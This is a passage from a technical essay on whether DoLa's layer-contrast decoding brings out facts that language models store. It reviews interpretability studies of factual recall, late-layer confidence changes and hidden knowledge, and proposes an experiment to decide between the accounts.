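The best support for the recall account comes from studies of how models recall facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". To find out at which layers information reaches the last word, where the model makes its prediction, they stopped that position from attending to selected earlier words over a few layers at a time.

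Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that recall has three steps:

1. The early feed-forward layers collect many facts about the subject at the position of its last token.
2. The relation, here ownership, reaches the last position of the sentence.
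3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching fact from the subject's position.

They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. To examine the first step, they applied the output head at the subject's last token and checked how many of the 50 most likely tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the higher layers, nearly 50% did. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top 50 tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback".

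*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar result for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and is smaller than GPT-2 Medium. It traces the model's answers about capitals to two attention heads, one in the tenth layer and one in the eleventh. Both carry the country's name to the last position, and the head in the tenth layer also helps turn the country into its capital. A model this small can therefore add facts late, so DoLa is unlikely to have failed on GPT-2 Medium because the model lacks late layers that add facts.

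DoLa compares predictions at the last position, where the answer does emerge in the later layers, so to that extent the recall account describes a real process. But Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, whereas DoLa is meant to correct wrong answers. Their results don't show whether the true answer also becomes more likely in the later layers when the model gives a false one.

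Extraction is also less selective than the recall account requires. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that respond mainly to the subject, mainly to the relation, or to both. When a model is asked which sport an athlete plays, a relation head raises the scores of many sports at once. A subject head may raise the scores of facts about the athlete that are unrelated to sport, which the paper calls misfiring. The right answer usually wins because several heads add to its score.

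In the Washington example, heads that respond to "capital" might raise the scores of many capitals, while heads that respond to "Washington" raise those of both Seattle and Olympia. DoLa's subtraction keeps the sum of these additions. If the late layers add more to Seattle's score than to Olympia's, the subtraction will favour Seattle even though the model was recalling facts. Some of the unwanted changes therefore come from the recall mechanism.

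Where recall happens also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than the feed-forward layers do. A range of candidate layers that suits LLaMA may therefore not suit Qwen.

### What the last layers do to confidence

Some late changes affect only how confident the model is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in the final layer of Llama 2 7B that strongly affect the entropy of the prediction but rarely change the top token. They write to parts of the hidden state that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This makes the hidden state longer, so the normalisation step shrinks it more, which reduces all the logits by about the same factor. The study also found neurons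 that adjust logits according to how common a token is.

A short calculation shows what DoLa does to such a change. Suppose the later layers only multiply the early logits by a constant $c$, so that $z_N = c\,z_M$. The contrastive score is then, apart from a constant,

$$z_N - z_M = \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right) z_N.$$

If $c$ is above one, the later layers have made the prediction sharper. The factor in brackets is then positive, so the token order stays the same and greedy decoding gives the same answer with or without DoLa. In the extreme case, the early layer is nearly uniform and $c$ is very large. If upper layers mostly sharpen preferences formed lower down, as Yu and colleagues argue, this would explain why recall scores hardly change.

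If $c$ is below one, the later layers have made the model less confident, and the factor is negative. DoLa then reverses the order of all the tokens that pass the mask. The following invented example uses $c = 0.5$:

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Seattle | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.72 |
| Spokane | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.97 |

Both layers rank Olympia first, and the late change contains no information about capitals, but DoLa still outputs "Spokane", the least likely of the three. Real layers never apply a pure rescaling, and no one has measured how often DoLa produces this kind of reversal. Still, a late loss of confidence can move an answer towards a falsehood even when the model has no false belief.

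### How well the output head reads earlier layers

Layer contrast assumes that an early exit shows what information is present at that depth. But a token could score low there even if the information is present, because it is in a form that the final layer's head cannot read. The token's score would then rise in later layers partly because the format changed.

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely earlier layers resemble the final one in models from several generations. It compares each layer's hidden state, logits and ten most likely tokens with those of the final layer, on 100 prompts from each of four tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The similarity rises early and fairly smoothly in Llama 2 7B, but in Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models it stays low through most of the network and climbs steeply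 near the end.

This late climb can't be only a change in confidence, because the similarity measure is the angle between the two sets of logits, which stays the same if every logit doubles. The list of top tokens also changes late, so the last layers must be reordering candidates as well as sharpening the prediction.

To test whether predictions from earlier layers were usable, Wei and colleagues let each model stop computing a token once its logits were close enough to the final ones, assuming the final logits were known in advance. Without losing more than five points of accuracy on MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip only 4.7% of its layers, and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

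Training also shifted decisions to later layers. In Pythia-12B, similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly across layers early in training, but by the end of training it stayed low through the middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning delayed the rise further. The pattern across layers varied little with the input, at least for hidden states, which suggests that late change is a general property of newer models and not specific to factual words.

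In such a model, subtracting an early layer amplifies nearly everything the network does, not only recall. This may help explain why DoLa's TruthfulQA gains under strict scoring appeared in LLaMA-7B and Pythia 6.9B but not in most newer models. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 7B has the smoother pattern and DoLa barely changed its scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would be a useful test because it is a recent model whose logits resemble the final ones from the early layers onward.

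Training a separate head for each layer would help show whether a layer lacks information or holds it in a form the ordinary head can't read. If a trained head already ranks "Olympia" first at layer 16, the later rise under the ordinary head is a change of format. Gera and colleagues trained such heads for GPT-2 Medium, and accuracy on LAMBADA still improved with depth. The later layers in that model therefore add something, but it is unclear from LAMBADA whether they add facts.

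### Facts a model holds but does not produce

The recall account also requires models to hold facts that they fail to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this hidden knowledge. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question with a set $C$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, a scoring method $S$ earns

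$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in C} \sum_{b \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(a) > S(b)\right].$$

Two correct phrasings and five wrong answers make ten pairs, and a method that ranks eight of them correctly scores 0.8. A score of 1 means perfect knowledge of that fact.

Gekhman and colleagues compared two kinds of methods for scoring answers. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer, or of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a simple classifier, trained on about 2,000 other questions, that uses the model's hidden state for a question and answer together. If the classifier ranks answers better than every external method, the model holds information that its output does not express.

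The test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In all three models, the classifier measured more knowledge than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise in $K$ from, say, 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the 40% is a simple average, the gap was about 49% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

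Hidden knowledge therefore exists, but the amount varies widely between models. Llama 3 has little, which might explain why contrast has little effect on recall in that family. This explanation fits Mistral less well, because Mistral has a lot of hidden knowledge and DoLa still left its TriviaQA score almost unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differ, and those in *Inside-Out* are deliberately hard to guess.

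Contrastive methods may also be unable to recover much of this knowledge. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model probably gives such an answer a probability below 0.3%, since 1,000 samples would miss a more likely answer less than 5% of the time. If the answer is a single token, the plausibility mask removes it unless even the top token has a probability below 3%. A longer answer could pass the mask, because three tokens with a probability of 14% each have a joint probability of about 0.3%.

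Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier scored highest improved accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding, which would raise a score of 25% to 28%. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that a further 40% relative improvement would be possible if the model also generated the answers that the classifier ranks first but the model never produces. The 12% gain is a useful guide to how much reordering plausible answers can help, though the classifier was trained on labelled examples, which contrastive decoding doesn't have.

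The classifier also has an easier task than DoLa, because it only has to classify a complete answer as correct or incorrect, while DoLa has to find the answer before the model has written it. Information that helps the classifier may not appear in the difference between two layers' next-token predictions.

### An experiment that would decide between the accounts

The two accounts differ most clearly on questions that the model knows but answers wrongly. Testing them requires an independent measure of knowledge, because choosing questions by whether DoLa answers them correctly would assume the conclusion. The experiment could work as follows:

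1. Choose questions with one short, unambiguous answer, and set some aside for training the classifier and choosing DoLa's layers.
2. On the remaining questions, use the classifier to measure what the model knows, across several wordings of each question.
3. Record the greedy answers, and sort the questions into those the model knows and answers correctly, those it knows but answers wrongly, and those it doesn't know.
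4. Answer every question again with DoLa, using greedy decoding and the same repetition penalty as before.
5. Repeat this with the embedding layer as the amateur, and with DoLa's contrast values shuffled among the tokens that pass the mask.
6. Count the corrected and spoiled answers in each group separately.

The shuffled version is essential because even random changes will correct some wrong answers. If DoLa brings out stored facts, it should correct many more known answers than unknown ones, and more than the shuffled version does, while making few right answers wrong. If it amplifies late changes in word preference, it should correct known and unknown answers at about the same rate when their final-layer probabilities are similar, and it should make about as many right answers wrong as it corrects.

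Suppose the test has 300 questions that the model knows and answers correctly, 200 that it knows but answers wrongly, and 500 that it doesn't know. If DoLa corrects 30 of the 200 but gets 30 of the 300 wrong, accuracy stays the same although the method has brought out 30 stored facts. An overall TriviaQA score would not show this. If the shuffled version corrects only 10 of the 200, the correction rates differ by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about three, so a test of this size could detect the difference.

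A more sensitive version would compare scores directly instead of waiting for answers to change. For each wrong answer, take the first token where the true answer $T$ and the model's false answer $F$ differ, and calculate

$$D = \log\frac{q_N(T)}{q_M(T)} - \log\frac{q_N(F)}{q_M(F)}.$$

A positive $D$ means the subtraction favours the true answer. If $D$ is usually positive for facts the model knows and close to zero on average for facts it doesn't know, late layers carry the signal that DoLa relies on. If $D$ is similar in both groups, the contrast reflects something other than stored knowledge.

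LLaMA-7B would again be the best model to start with. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct would be a good second choice, because it had the most hidden knowledge to bring out.
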